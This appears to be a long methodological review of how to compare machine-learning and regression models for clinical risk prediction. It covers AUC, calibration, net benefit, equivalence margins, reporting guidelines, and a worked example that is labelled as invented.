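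In *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (2026), a neural network had no clear lead over Cox regression, even with data on 3.5 million people and thousands of predictors. The researchers followed Swedes aged 50 or over, of whom 142,327 broke a hip. They defined 139,980 variables from national registers and used 2,500 of them in a neural network for survival data. Its AUC at two years was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for a version with 35 predictors. Cox regression had similar AUCs with 35 and with 400 predictors.

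Smaller clinical studies reached similar conclusions. In *Advanced artificial intelligence vs simpler models for 1-year death prediction among patients*, a haemodialysis study, K, Flythe and colleagues (2026) concluded that modern methods need a lot of data to justify the computation they require, but that richer predictors seemed to help every model. In *Practical Limits of Preoperative Registry-based Risk Prediction After Bariatric Surgery*, Monshizadeh, Rezvani and colleagues (2026) found that logistic regression and XGBoost both predicted complications of weight-loss surgery poorly for individual patients. They expect information collected around the time of the operation to improve predictions more than a more complex algorithm would.

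Reviews of individual conditions have not found a consistent winner either. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, on infections after abdominal surgery, found no algorithm that was best across settings. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* found overlapping AUCs for trees, penalised regression, simple rules and neural networks, and several models lost the advantage they had shown in internal validation when they were validated externally. Most studies in such reviews are too small to rank algorithms, so we would expect no consistent winner even if a modest average difference existed.

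### Where flexible methods gain

Flexible methods have the clearest advantage when the input is a raw signal or image rather than a table of chosen measurements. An electrocardiogram (ECG) contains thousands of voltages that mean little individually. Before fitting a regression, someone has to reduce the trace to a few numbers, such as the heart rate or the length of an interval, and this loses whatever those numbers omit. A neural network can learn which features to use directly from the raw trace or image.

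In *Artificial intelligence-enhanced ECG score for perioperative risk assessment in non-cardiac surgery*, a neural network read ECG images from 46,135 adults before surgery. Its AUC for death within 30 days was 0.909, compared with 0.725 for a widely used cardiac risk index. That gap of 0.184 is far larger than any in the tables discussed so far. But the network and the index used different information, so the gap reflects both the ECG data and the network. The network also only slightly outperformed the ASA class, an anaesthetist's one-digit rating of the patient's general health, which had an AUC of 0.886. Only about 157 patients (0.34%) died, so this difference of 0.023 could well be due to chance.

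A language model's advantage can also depend on whether the data include text. WashU's *Foundation AI model predicts postoperative risks from clinical notes* reports that language models adapted to surgical notes predicted complications significantly better than traditional machine learning. In the surgical preprint, classifiers built on a language model's representation of the patients had AUCs of 0.736 to 0.945, no better than the models designed for tables. Every model in the preprint used the same table of 69 variables, so the language model had no surgeons' notes to draw on.

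On ordinary tabular data, flexible methods should gain most when there are strong interactions or nonlinear effects that the analyst would not think to add to a regression, and enough events to learn them. The number of events required depends on the algorithm and the strength of the pattern, so there is no single sample size at which boosting overtakes regression. Foundation models weaken the link between flexibility and sample size because they are trained on patterns typical of tables before they are applied to any patient data.

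Having many predictors is a weaker reason to choose a flexible algorithm than it seems, since penalised regression can also handle thousands. Vereijken, Reps and colleagues examined the effect of using more predictors in *High AUROC, high instability*, a study for OHDSI, an international network for research on health databases. They predicted dementia, lung cancer and colorectal cancer with the LASSO, a penalised regression, using age and sex only, 51 chosen predictors, or everything in the database. They trained on samples with 350 to 5,000 events and refitted each model on 200 bootstrap samples. Using everything increased overfitting and made individual patients' predicted risks less stable, even where it improved the AUC. The study varied the predictors and not the algorithm, but a flexible method with the same predictors has even more ways to fit chance patterns.

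### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert proved in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), states that all algorithms have the same average error on cases unlike any in the training data, if one averages over every possible relationship between predictors and outcome, weighting each equally. Papers that find different winners on different datasets often cite it. Tama and Lim, for example, consider their varying results consistent with the theorem and describe it as ruling out a single best classifier for all problems. The theorem is both stronger and less relevant than their description suggests.

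Suppose three yes-or-no predictors define eight kinds of patient, and the outcome depends only on the kind. The training data contain six kinds, leaving out X and Y. AUC can be calculated on these two only if one has the event and the other doesn't, which can happen in two ways. An algorithm that ranks X above Y is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its average AUC is 0.5. The average is the same if it ranks Y above X or gives them equal risks. The training data can't help, because the outcomes of the other six kinds are equally compatible with every possible outcome for X and Y.

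Under this assumption, neither an algorithm nor a doctor's experience could predict outcomes for new kinds of patient better than a coin toss. Since prediction models do work on new patients, the assumption must be false for medicine. Risks usually change gradually with age or blood pressure, and patients with similar measurements tend to have similar outcomes. An algorithm suited to these patterns can be better than another on nearly every clinical dataset without contradicting the theorem.

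Sampling error alone would produce different winners on different datasets even if one algorithm were always slightly better, so changing winners don't confirm the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem does establish that an algorithm can be superior only if its assumptions match the data to some degree. TabPFN's assumptions, for example, come from the artificial tables its developers chose to train it on, and only tests on many hospital datasets can show how closely those tables resemble real patient data.

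## When a difference in AUC matters to patients

With enough patients, a statistical test can detect a difference between two models that is too small to change anyone's care. *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models* (Yan, 2026) used the health records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland, 8,489 of whom had a fall or a related injury in the following year. It compared a plain version of Cox regression, the standard method for time-to-event data, with a version that had fewer predictors but added some nonlinear terms and interactions suggested by a random survival forest.

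The study measured performance with the C-index, which extends the AUC to time-to-event data. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient who had the event earlier also had the higher predicted risk. It was 0.719 for the augmented model (95% confidence interval 0.708 to 0.731) and 0.715 for the baseline (0.702 to 0.727). The difference was 0.004 (0.001 to 0.007). The three intervals imply a correlation of about 0.97 between the two estimates, which is why the difference is estimated more precisely than either C-index.

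So the augmented model very probably ranks these patients better, ordering about four more pairs in every thousand correctly. Whether that would prevent any falls depends on which pairs changed order and what doctors would do differently as a result, and the C-index doesn't measure either of these.

### What the AUC averages over

At any threshold, a model's sensitivity is the share of events it flags as high-risk, and its specificity is the share of non-events it leaves unflagged. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) points out that the AUC is the average sensitivity over all specificities, each counted equally. That includes a specificity of 5%, where nearly every healthy patient would get the treatment. Doctors would usually consider a much narrower range. For example, in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and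 colleagues (2024) discussed with clinicians from several countries how high the risk of cancer should be before a woman with an ovarian tumour has advanced surgery. The answers ranged from a 5% risk to a 40% risk.

A threshold also reflects how many unnecessary treatments a doctor will accept for each necessary one. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 10% accepts up to nine, because a risk of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9.

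Suppose two models each sort the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the event, into a few risk groups, and both models' predicted risks are correct.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk group | 350 patients at 23% (80 events) | 90 patients at 50% (45 events) |
| Next group | 650 patients at 3% (20 events) | 455 patients at 11% (50 events) |
| Lowest-risk group | none | 455 patients at 1% (5 events) |
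| AUC | 0.750 | 0.814 |
| Events flagged at a 10% threshold | 80 | 95 |
| Non-events flagged at a 10% threshold | 270 | 450 |

Model B's AUC is 0.064 higher than model A's. At the 10% threshold, model B finds 15 more events than model A but flags 180 more non-events. That is 12 unnecessary treatments for each additional event, and a doctor who chooses a 10% threshold is willing to accept only nine. Model A is therefore the better choice at this threshold.

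This can happen because the two ROC curves cross. Model A's curve is higher only where a model flags between about 25% and 39% of non-events, which corresponds to thresholds from about 8% to 13%. Model B is at least as good at all other thresholds, and the AUC counts them whether or not anyone would use them. Hand argues that crossing curves are likely in practice because researchers usually compare classifiers with similar performance. He cites a study of ten datasets in which a single classifier had the highest curve throughout on only one dataset.

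### Hand's objection to the AUC

Crossing curves were a familiar problem by 2009. Hand's own objection goes further, and starts from the cost of mistakes. Suppose that, at a threshold of t, flagging a non-event costs t and missing an event costs 1 − t. At 10%, a missed event is then nine times as costly. Someone who doesn't know the right threshold could calculate the smallest achievable cost per patient at many thresholds and average the results. Hand proved that the AUC amounts to such an average:

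average cost = 2 × (share with the event) × (share without it) × (1 − AUC)

For model A, this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.045. The problem is that the thresholds in the average come from the model's own predictions. For model A, the AUC gives 65% of the weight to a threshold of 3% and 35% to a threshold of 23%. For model B, the thresholds are 1%, 11% and 50%. But how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to operate unnecessarily depends on the disease and the treatment, so it should be the same for every model. Hand compared letting the thresholds vary by model to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person's height.

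Hand's alternative, the H measure, applies the same weights to every classifier. Researchers can choose the weights, but the original default is a symmetrical curve that peaks where both kinds of mistake are equally serious. This default puts only about 10% of its weight on thresholds below 20%, where many medical decisions lie. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, restated the objection to AUC and revised the default.

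The main reply was Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri's *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011). They agreed with the algebra but noted that the objection does not affect the AUC as a measure of ranking, because the probability that an event ranks above a non-event means the same thing for every model. They also traced the incoherence to Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. If users instead take the predicted risk of a randomly chosen patient as the threshold, and every cost ratio is equally likely, then the expected cost falls linearly as the AUC rises, with the same weights for every model.

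That defence works mathematically, but no clinic sets its threshold by picking a patient at random. Both sides also assume a user who has no idea how much worse one kind of error is than the other, whereas doctors can usually give a plausible range. Neither side disputes two points that are useful for clinical comparisons: the AUC is a sound measure of ranking, and a gap in AUC isn't the same as a gap in the quality of decisions. Van Calster and colleagues similarly defend the AUC as a measure of how well a model separates patients, but say that no AUC value is high enough to call a model useful.

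### Calibration

A doctor who compares a predicted risk with a threshold also needs that risk to be accurate. A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event, and likewise for other risks. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women whose data were not used to develop it, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than the predicted risks implied. Correcting the predictions with a simple formula brought them closer to the observed frequencies and left the AUC unchanged.

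Predicted risks can also be right on average but too extreme, which the calibration slope measures. A slope below 1 means that high risks are too high and low risks are too low, a typical result of overfitting. In the falls study, the two main models had almost the same slope (0.962 and 0.961). When Yan repeated the analysis with all 409 available predictors, the augmented model had a C-index of 0.722 and a slope of 0.952, while the baseline had a C-index of 0.713 and a slope of 0.846. If both models are right on average, a predicted risk of 20% then means a true risk of roughly 19% in the augmented model and 16% in the baseline. For a doctor with a threshold of 18%, this difference could easily matter more than the 0.009 difference in the C-index.

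A significance test is a poor way to check calibration or to judge whether an AUC gap matters, because its result depends partly on sample size. In *Pre-existing and machine learning-based models for cardiovascular risk prediction*, a study of 222,998 Korean adults, a neural network had a C-statistic of 0.751, significantly higher than the 0.738 of an established American equation. Both models had significant calibration errors on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a traditional test of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues call this test outdated because it can reject a model for trivial errors in a very large study and miss serious errors in a small one. They recommend plotting observed frequencies against predicted risks.

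### Net benefit

Net benefit combines ranking, calibration and the costs of mistakes in one number. At a threshold t, it is

net benefit = (true positives / patients) − (false positives / patients) × t/(1 − t)

where true positives are the events that the model flags and false positives are the non-events that it flags. The last factor is the odds at the threshold, which is 1/9 for a threshold of 10%.

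Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the event, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70% flags 80 events and 270 non-events. Its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.270/9 = 0.050, which is as good as finding 50 events per 1,000 patients with no false positives. A second model that finds two more events with the same number of false positives has a net benefit of 0.082 − 0.030 = 0.052. Avoiding 18 false positives instead would raise net benefit by the same amount. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and in this example so does treating everybody, since 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0.

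The first of these is model A from the earlier example. Model B, with the higher AUC, has a net benefit of 0.095 − 0.450/9 = 0.045. If a programming error divided all of model A's risks by three, its AUC would still be 0.750. But its high-risk group would have a predicted risk of about 8%, so the doctor would treat nobody and the net benefit would be 0.

Comparing a model with treating everybody can also show how much benefit a high AUC brings. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and 164 of the 460 benign tumours. That gives a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for advanced surgery on every woman. Operating on everyone already had a high net benefit because almost half of the women had cancer. ADNEX's advantage of 0.014 is equivalent to avoiding about 13 unnecessary operations per 100 women without missing any cancers. This gain is worthwhile, but its size can't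 be inferred from the AUC of 0.91.

Thresholds differ between doctors and patients, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, called a decision curve. Gaps between these curves also have sampling error. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires* compared six models for detecting cognitive impairment in people with Parkinson's disease. One logistic regression had the highest or nearly the highest net benefit at thresholds from 10% to 60%, but its confidence band was wide and overlapped the other curves, so the paper advises caution.

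It is less clear whether that uncertainty should affect a decision. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) argue in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Someone hurrying home should take the bus route that has been faster on average, even if the difference could be due to chance. This is a good argument about choosing between two models that are equally easy to use, but it doesn't justify publishing a ranking, which is a claim about what other people would find.

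In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures. They consider four outputs essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. They also assess whether each measure is "proper", meaning that no model can be expected to score better than one that predicts the correct probabilities. Accuracy and the F1 score, which many machine learning papers report, are not proper at most clinical thresholds. Ranking models by accuracy could therefore place a model with wrong risks above one with correct risks.

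### Equal AUCs, different risks for the same patient

Two models with the same AUC can give the same patient very different risk estimates. Suppose one model uses only age and the other uses only a blood test. An old patient with a normal test result might have a risk of 20% in the first model and 5% in the second. Both models could be well calibrated, because 20% could be the average risk for people of that age and 5% the average for people with that result.

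*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) applied 19 techniques to the records of 3.6 million patients in England. The models predicted cardiovascular disease with similar C-statistics, about 0.87, but often gave the same patient different risks. For patients with a risk of about 10% according to QRISK3, an established score, a random forest predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2% and a neural network predicted 2.4% to 7.2%. Of the 223,815 patients whose QRISK3 risk was above 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below that level with another model. Part of the disagreement arose because some models treated patients who had left the database as if they had stayed healthy, and so predicted risks that were too low.

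Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, avoided that problem by predicting a diagnosis instead of a future event. They used the same six predictors to fit five algorithms to data from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, of whom 1,146 had one. Three of the models had an AUC of 0.84, but they classified patients very differently at a threshold of 2%, which is low because a missed clot can be fatal. The last column below is calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

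| Model (AUC 0.84) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Net benefit at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.173 |
| Ridge logistic regression | 1.00 | 0 | 0.172 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.150 |

The ridge model flagged everyone, so its net benefit was the same as that of sending every patient for further tests. The neural network's net benefit was lower than that because it missed 18% of the clots. It had the same AUC as logistic regression, but its net benefit was 0.023 lower, equivalent to finding 23 fewer clots per 1,000 patients.

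Yusufujiang and colleagues describe both models as well calibrated and attribute the difference to patients near the threshold. However, about 5% of the patients whom the neural network placed below 2% did have a clot. Its lowest predicted risks were therefore too low, in the range that matters for this decision. The overall calibration plot evidently did not show this. The researchers also measured performance on the same patients they had used to fit the models, so the figures could differ for new patients.

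One patient in this study had a predicted risk of 1.1% from logistic regression, 1.2% from the neural network, 2.8% from ridge regression, 10% from a support vector machine and 0% from a random forest. Whether that patient had further tests would have depended on the algorithm used. Another patient's predicted risks ranged from 3% to 37%, all above the threshold for further tests, so the decision would have been the same with any of the algorithms.

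More data reduces only some of this disagreement. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer at each of three sample sizes and applied them to the same 100 patients. The models differed in their training patients, their algorithm and settings, how they defined measurements or filled in missing ones, and which hospital supplied the data.

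| | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Typical range of one patient's risk, same method throughout | 22 percentage points | 4 points |
| Models that disagree with the majority at a 10% threshold, same method | 6% | 1% |
| Models that disagree with the majority, all methods and hospitals | 12% | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, the predicted risks for a single patient still spanned 39 percentage points on average across all the methods and hospitals, although the mean AUC was 0.92 to 0.93. The large training sets were synthetic, modelled on 1,022 real patients. Barreñada and colleagues still consider a model justified if decisions based on it do more good than harm on average, even though another equally good model would treat some patients differently. They ask doctors to treat a predicted risk as one input to a conversation with the patient.

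Algorithms with nearly equal accuracy can differ in how stable their predictions are for individual patients. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained several models 100 times on simulated samples of 500 patients. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the predicted risk typically varied over a range of 26 percentage points with logistic regression and 49 with a two-layer neural network, though their average accuracy was 73.4% and 73.0%. When only the random seed changed, the network's predictions varied over a range of 14 points, while logistic regression's stayed the same. In data from a heart attack trial, the network's predictions again varied more, but mostly for patients far above the 7% threshold, where the variation need not change the decision.

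Miller and Blume recommend choosing the more stable model when performance is similar. Stability is a sensible tie-breaker, but it does not by itself make a model good, since a model that predicts a 10% risk for every patient is perfectly stable.

### Choosing an equivalence margin

Researchers can derive the margin for an equivalence test from the consequences of using the models.

1. Name the decision and the threshold, for example a referral at a risk of 10%.
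2. List what the better-ranked model would cost for each patient, such as an additional blood test or a few minutes of data entry.
3. Ask doctors and patients how many people they would put through this to find one more event.
4. Take the reciprocal. If the answer is 200 people, the margin is 1/200 = 0.005 in net benefit.

Vickers and colleagues describe a closely related quantity, "test harm", which researchers subtract from a model's net benefit before comparing the model with others. Test harm is larger for a model that needs an invasive procedure than for one that uses only routine records.

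Translating this margin into a gap in AUC requires further assumptions. The simplest is that one model's sensitivity is higher by the same amount at every specificity. The gap in AUC then equals that amount, because AUC is the average sensitivity across all specificities. The gain in net benefit is the gap multiplied by the share of patients who have the event.

| Patients with the event | Net benefit from an AUC gap of 0.02 | Patients per additional event found | AUC gap worth 0.005 in net benefit |
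|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 500 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.008 | 125 | 0.0125 |

The same clinical margin corresponds to an AUC gap of about 0.01 for a common outcome and 0.05 for a less common one. For a rare outcome, it corresponds to a gap larger than any two better-than-chance models could have. If the additional test were twice as burdensome, all the gaps in the last column would double. So no single AUC margin suits every clinical problem. Using 0.02 or 0.05 because other papers did does not justify the choice.

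Even for one problem, a difference in AUC can't be reliably translated into a difference in net benefit if the ROC curves cross. Model B, for example, had a higher AUC but a lower net benefit. When researchers know the decision threshold, they should set the margin in net benefit and test against it directly.

### Small gains for millions of people

A serious argument for valuing even tiny gains in AUC is that health services apply some risk scores to whole populations, where a fraction of a percentage point can be many people. *Can machine-learning improve cardiovascular risk prediction using routine clinical data?* (Weng, Reps and colleagues, 2017) starts by observing that existing approaches miss many people who would benefit from preventive treatment, while others get treatment they don't need. It compares four algorithms with an established score in 378,256 British patients.

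In the falls study, 3.85% of the patients had a fall. If the AUC gain of 0.004 were spread evenly over all specificities, net benefit would rise by roughly 0.004 × 0.0385 = 0.00015, or one additional fall identified for every 6,500 patients. Only some of these falls would be preventable.

But any extra work per patient also adds up. If the better model required two more minutes of data entry per patient, a million patients would take an extra 33,000 hours, or more than 200 hours for each additional fall identified. Adding patients doesn't improve that ratio; it only spreads out one-time costs, such as developing the model and installing the software. The argument is therefore strongest when a computer can calculate the risk from data already in the record.

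The gain also has to exist where the health service will use the model. A lead of 0.004 measured in one region could reverse in another, or disappear as gradient boosting's lead of 0.01 did in the brain injury comparison. A small loss adds up across millions of patients just as a small gain does. Anyone who argues that a small gain matters because the population is large therefore needs evidence from several sites that the model improves decisions at the threshold in use and stays well calibrated.

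The augmented falls model meets part of this standard. It used the same records as the baseline, had 70 parameters instead of 73 and was equally well calibrated, so within Lothian there is little reason not to prefer it. If it had required a new questionnaire for every patient, an AUC gain of 0.004 would hardly have justified the extra work.

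## An evaluation procedure for comparing classifiers

Researchers should make most decisions in a comparison before fitting any model, because seeing the AUCs will make some choices look better than others. The steps below are in the order the decisions come up.

1. State which claim the study will test, because claims about two fitted models, about algorithms at one sample size and about clinical data in general each need different data.
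2. Trace the records to real patients and check when staff recorded each predictor, because no significance test can detect invented rows or a predictor that gives away the outcome.
3. Fix the primary measure, the equivalence margin and the list of comparisons in a dated protocol, so that the results cannot influence them.
4. Calculate the smallest gap that the sample could detect, because a study that would miss a gap as large as the margin can only describe its results.
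5. Give every algorithm the same patients, candidate predictors, folds and tuning budget, and give logistic regression its non-linear terms, so that the gap does not come from unequal effort.
6. Keep tuning, variable selection and the filling-in of missing values inside the training parts, as nested cross-validation does, because test patients must not influence the models.
7. Report the paired difference with a valid interval, because separate intervals for each AUC do not show how uncertain the gap is. The corrected t-test or SHARP can supply the interval for cross-validated results, and DeLong's method for fixed models on new patients.
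8. Add calibration and net benefit at the threshold that doctors will use, because the AUC measures neither.
9. Test at other sites, for example by internal-external validation, because an interval from one hospital leaves out the differences between hospitals.
10. Report ties as ties, because readers will take the order of the rows in a table as a finding.

An equal tuning budget can mean the same number of configurations or the same computing time for each algorithm, and both definitions have drawbacks. Fifty configurations cover the penalty of a logistic regression densely but XGBoost's six or seven hyperparameters only thinly. With equal computing time, the search for the regression would run to thousands of configurations because each fit is so quick. Either definition is defensible if the researchers choose it in advance and report how many configurations they tried for each algorithm.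 They can also plot the AUC from the inner folds against the number of configurations tried. If XGBoost's curve is still rising at 50, its budget was too small.

### The comparison in pseudocode

The pseudocode covers steps 5 to 7 and the verdict in step 10, for a claim about algorithms tested on one dataset.

```
# Fixed in the protocol
algorithms = logistic regression with splines, random forest,
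             XGBoost, support vector machine
reference  = logistic regression with splines
K = 5 folds;  R = 10 repeats;  budget = 50 settings per algorithm
margin = largest AUC gap too small to matter

for r = 1 to R:
    divide the patients into K folds with equal event rates (seed r)
    for k = 1 to K:
        test  = fold k
        train = the other folds
        for each algorithm a:
            cross-validate up to 50 settings within train,
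                repeating all data preparation in each inner fold
            model = a, refitted on all of train with its best setting
            save model's predicted risks for test
            auc[a, r, k] = AUC of those risks

for each algorithm a except the reference:
    d    = auc[a] - auc[reference]          # R x K paired differences
    gap  = mean(d)
    se   = sd(d) * sqrt(1/(R*K) + n_test/n_train)
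    P    = two-sided P-value of gap/se, with R*K - 1 degrees of freedom
    ci90 = 90% interval for the gap, from the same se

    different  = P * (number of comparisons) < 0.05
    equivalent = ci90 lies entirely between -margin and +margin

    if different and equivalent:   report "real, but too small to matter"
    else if different:             report "different", with the interval
    else if equivalent:            report "equivalent within the margin"
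    else:                          report "unresolved", with the interval
```

All algorithms use the same folds in each repeat, so the differences are paired. With five inner folds, each algorithm needs up to 10 × 5 × (50 × 5 + 1) = 12,550 fits. An ordinary computer can manage that for a few hundred patients.

The verdict from most small studies will be "unresolved," a term that published papers rarely use. It differs from "equivalent" because the data are still consistent with a gap large enough to matter.

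### A study of 400 patients

Suppose researchers at one hospital want to predict which patients will return as emergencies within 30 days of discharge. They have data on 400 patients, of whom 60 returned, and 13 candidate predictors. The hospital plans to refit the model every year, so the claim is about how algorithms perform when trained on samples of this size.

After checking the data, the researchers remove one predictor, the number of follow-up calls after discharge. Nurses recorded it partly in response to patients getting worse, so it would not be known at the time of prediction. Of the remaining 12 predictors, six are continuous. A spline with three knots uses two coefficients for each of these, which gives logistic regression 18 coefficients. That is a lot for 60 events, so the researchers add a penalty and tune its strength.

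The primary measure is the AUC, and the protocol lists three comparisons, each against logistic regression. To set the margin, the doctors say they would accept the extra work of using a more complex model for 200 patients to find one more readmission, which is a gain in net benefit of 1/200 = 0.005. Since 15% of patients are readmitted, the simple conversion described earlier gives an AUC margin of 0.005/0.15 = 0.033.

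The researchers then estimate the expected precision. For an AUC near 0.78 with 60 events and 340 non-events, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.037. If two AUCs have a correlation of 0.90, the gap between them has a standard error of 0.016, and the study would have 80% power only for a gap of at least 0.046. The corrected t-test also allows for variation from training. Each fold has a fifth of the patients, so the fold differences should have a standard deviation of about 0.016 × √5 = 0.037. Multiplying by √(1/50 + 80/320) = 0.52 gives a standard error of 0.019, which raises the detectable gap to 0.053, well above the margin. The study also has almost no chance of showing equivalence, so the researchers label the comparison as descriptive in the protocol.

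These are the invented results.

| Algorithm | AUC | Lead over logistic regression | P, usual t-test | 95% interval, corrected | 90% interval, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.797 | 0.019 | 0.002 | −0.023 to 0.061 | −0.016 to 0.054 |
| Random forest | 0.789 | 0.011 | 0.04 | −0.027 to 0.049 | −0.020 to 0.042 |
| Logistic regression with splines | 0.778 | | | | |
| Support vector machine | 0.768 | −0.010 | 0.02 | −0.041 to 0.021 | −0.036 to 0.016 |

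All three differences would be significant under the usual t-test. With the correction, every 95% interval includes zero, and allowing for three comparisons would widen the intervals by about another quarter. None of the 90% intervals lies within ±0.033, so all three comparisons are unresolved.

XGBoost's 90% interval stays above −0.033, so XGBoost is unlikely to be worse than logistic regression by more than the margin. But logistic regression could be worse than XGBoost by 0.05, which is more than the margin, so the researchers can't justify choosing it by saying it performs as well.

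At a risk threshold of 10%, logistic regression flags 48 of the 60 readmissions and 130 other patients, for a net benefit of (48 − 130/9)/400 = 0.084. XGBoost flags 47 readmissions and 118 other patients, for a net benefit of 0.085. The difference before rounding is 0.0008, equivalent to finding one more readmission for every 1,200 patients. The calibration slopes are 0.93 for logistic regression and 0.81 for XGBoost, so XGBoost's predicted risks are more exaggerated.

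A typical paper would conclude:

> XGBoost had the best discrimination (AUC 0.797) and significantly outperformed logistic regression (P = 0.002). It is the preferred method for predicting readmission because it can capture complex interactions.

The data do not support either sentence. The P-value treats 50 overlapping folds as 50 experiments, nobody tested whether interactions produced the lead, and "the preferred method" extends the claim to other hospitals. The study does support this:

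> In 400 patients at one hospital, 60 of whom were readmitted, XGBoost's cross-validated AUC was 0.019 higher than that of logistic regression with splines (95% interval −0.023 to 0.061). The study was too small to rank the four algorithms or to show that they are equivalent. We chose logistic regression because its predicted risks were closer to the observed frequencies and our staff can check its calculations. We have not tested it elsewhere.

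If the true gap were 0.019, detecting it in the same way would take roughly nine times as many patients, or about 3,750 patients with 560 readmissions.

### The strongest sentence for each kind of evidence

The table assumes that the researchers followed the other steps and that A came out ahead.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it usually permits | Still unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| One small dataset | "A's AUC was 0.02 higher than B's in these patients, and the interval includes zero." | "A is better than B", and also "A and B perform equally well" |
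| One large dataset from one hospital | "At this hospital, with training sets of this size, A ranks patients better than B by 0.01 to 0.03." | "A is better for predicting this outcome" |
| Several hospitals, one outcome | "A is better on average at hospitals like these, and at a new one we expect a gap between −0.01 and 0.05." | "A is better for clinical data" |
| Many datasets on different outcomes | "On clinical datasets like these, A usually produces better models than B, and we expect it to lead by more than the margin on 40% of new ones." | "A will be better on your data" |

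A small dataset can occasionally support a stronger claim if the gap is very large. The evidence in any row is not enough to explain why A is better, which requires an experiment such as removing interactions from the trees.

### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI require

TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline by Collins and colleagues, has 27 main items, and most of the steps above correspond to at least one of them. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) gives its fullest instruction on comparisons under item 12e. Researchers who compare several models should explain how they compared them and what criteria they used to judge one superior. Under item 12c, they should explain how they chose the model they put forward and whether they repeated every step, including tuning, during internal validation. Other items require a justification of the sample size, confidence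 intervals for performance, and either a link to the protocol or a statement that none exists.

All of these items concern reporting. As Collins and colleagues note, TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. Researchers could therefore satisfy the items on comparison by writing that they had no protocol, compared the AUCs by eye and chose the model with the highest. The checklist requires confidence intervals for each model's performance, but not for the difference between two models. The sample size item is more relevant to ranking, because the study has to be large enough to answer its research question. If that question is which algorithm is best, the sample size calculation should be based on the difference in AUC, though this is not explicit in the checklist.

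*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of a study, not its reporting. It has 16 signalling questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. Several evaluation questions match steps in the procedure. They cover whether the sample size was reasonable, whether there was evidence that the researchers avoided leakage, whether resampling repeated all the development steps, and whether they evaluated the model appropriately, for example on calibration, discrimination and net benefit.

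None of the 34 questions covers whether a difference between two models is real. An assessor reviewing a study of five algorithms completes a separate assessment for each. Moons and colleagues distinguish bias, a systematic error in measured performance, from imprecision, which comes from a small evaluation sample. That distinction is sound, but it means that two models can both have a low risk of bias while the gap between them is entirely due to chance. Separate assessments can also miss unequal treatment, such as trying 50 settings for one algorithm and one for another. The five signalling items in the 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues directly compare how the two sides were treated, so they are a useful supplement when judging a ranking.

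PROBAST+AI does not always penalise a lack of external validation. Assessors may change a high risk of bias to low if the researchers developed the model on a large dataset and validated it internally, and the other domains raise no concerns. This is reasonable when judging a model's performance in the population it was developed on, but a low rating doesn't support ranking algorithms at other hospitals.

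Researchers do not always follow reporting guidelines. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022) checked 152 machine learning studies from 2018 and 2019 against the original TRIPOD checklist. The median study met 38.7% of the items, and only 5.9% of studies fully reported the model's predictive performance. The studies predate TRIPOD+AI, which was meant to address this problem, so these figures don't measure its effect.

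### Sharing the code and the predictions

A methods section seldom describes every choice that can change a ranking, such as the seed, the settings tried or the order of data preparation. Code records these choices, but few researchers publish it. A 2026 review in *Nature Medicine*, led by researchers at MIT and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, examined about 4,000 prediction studies. Only 12% had shared code, and that code was rarely reproducible, according to a Dana-Farber press release on OncLive, *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026).

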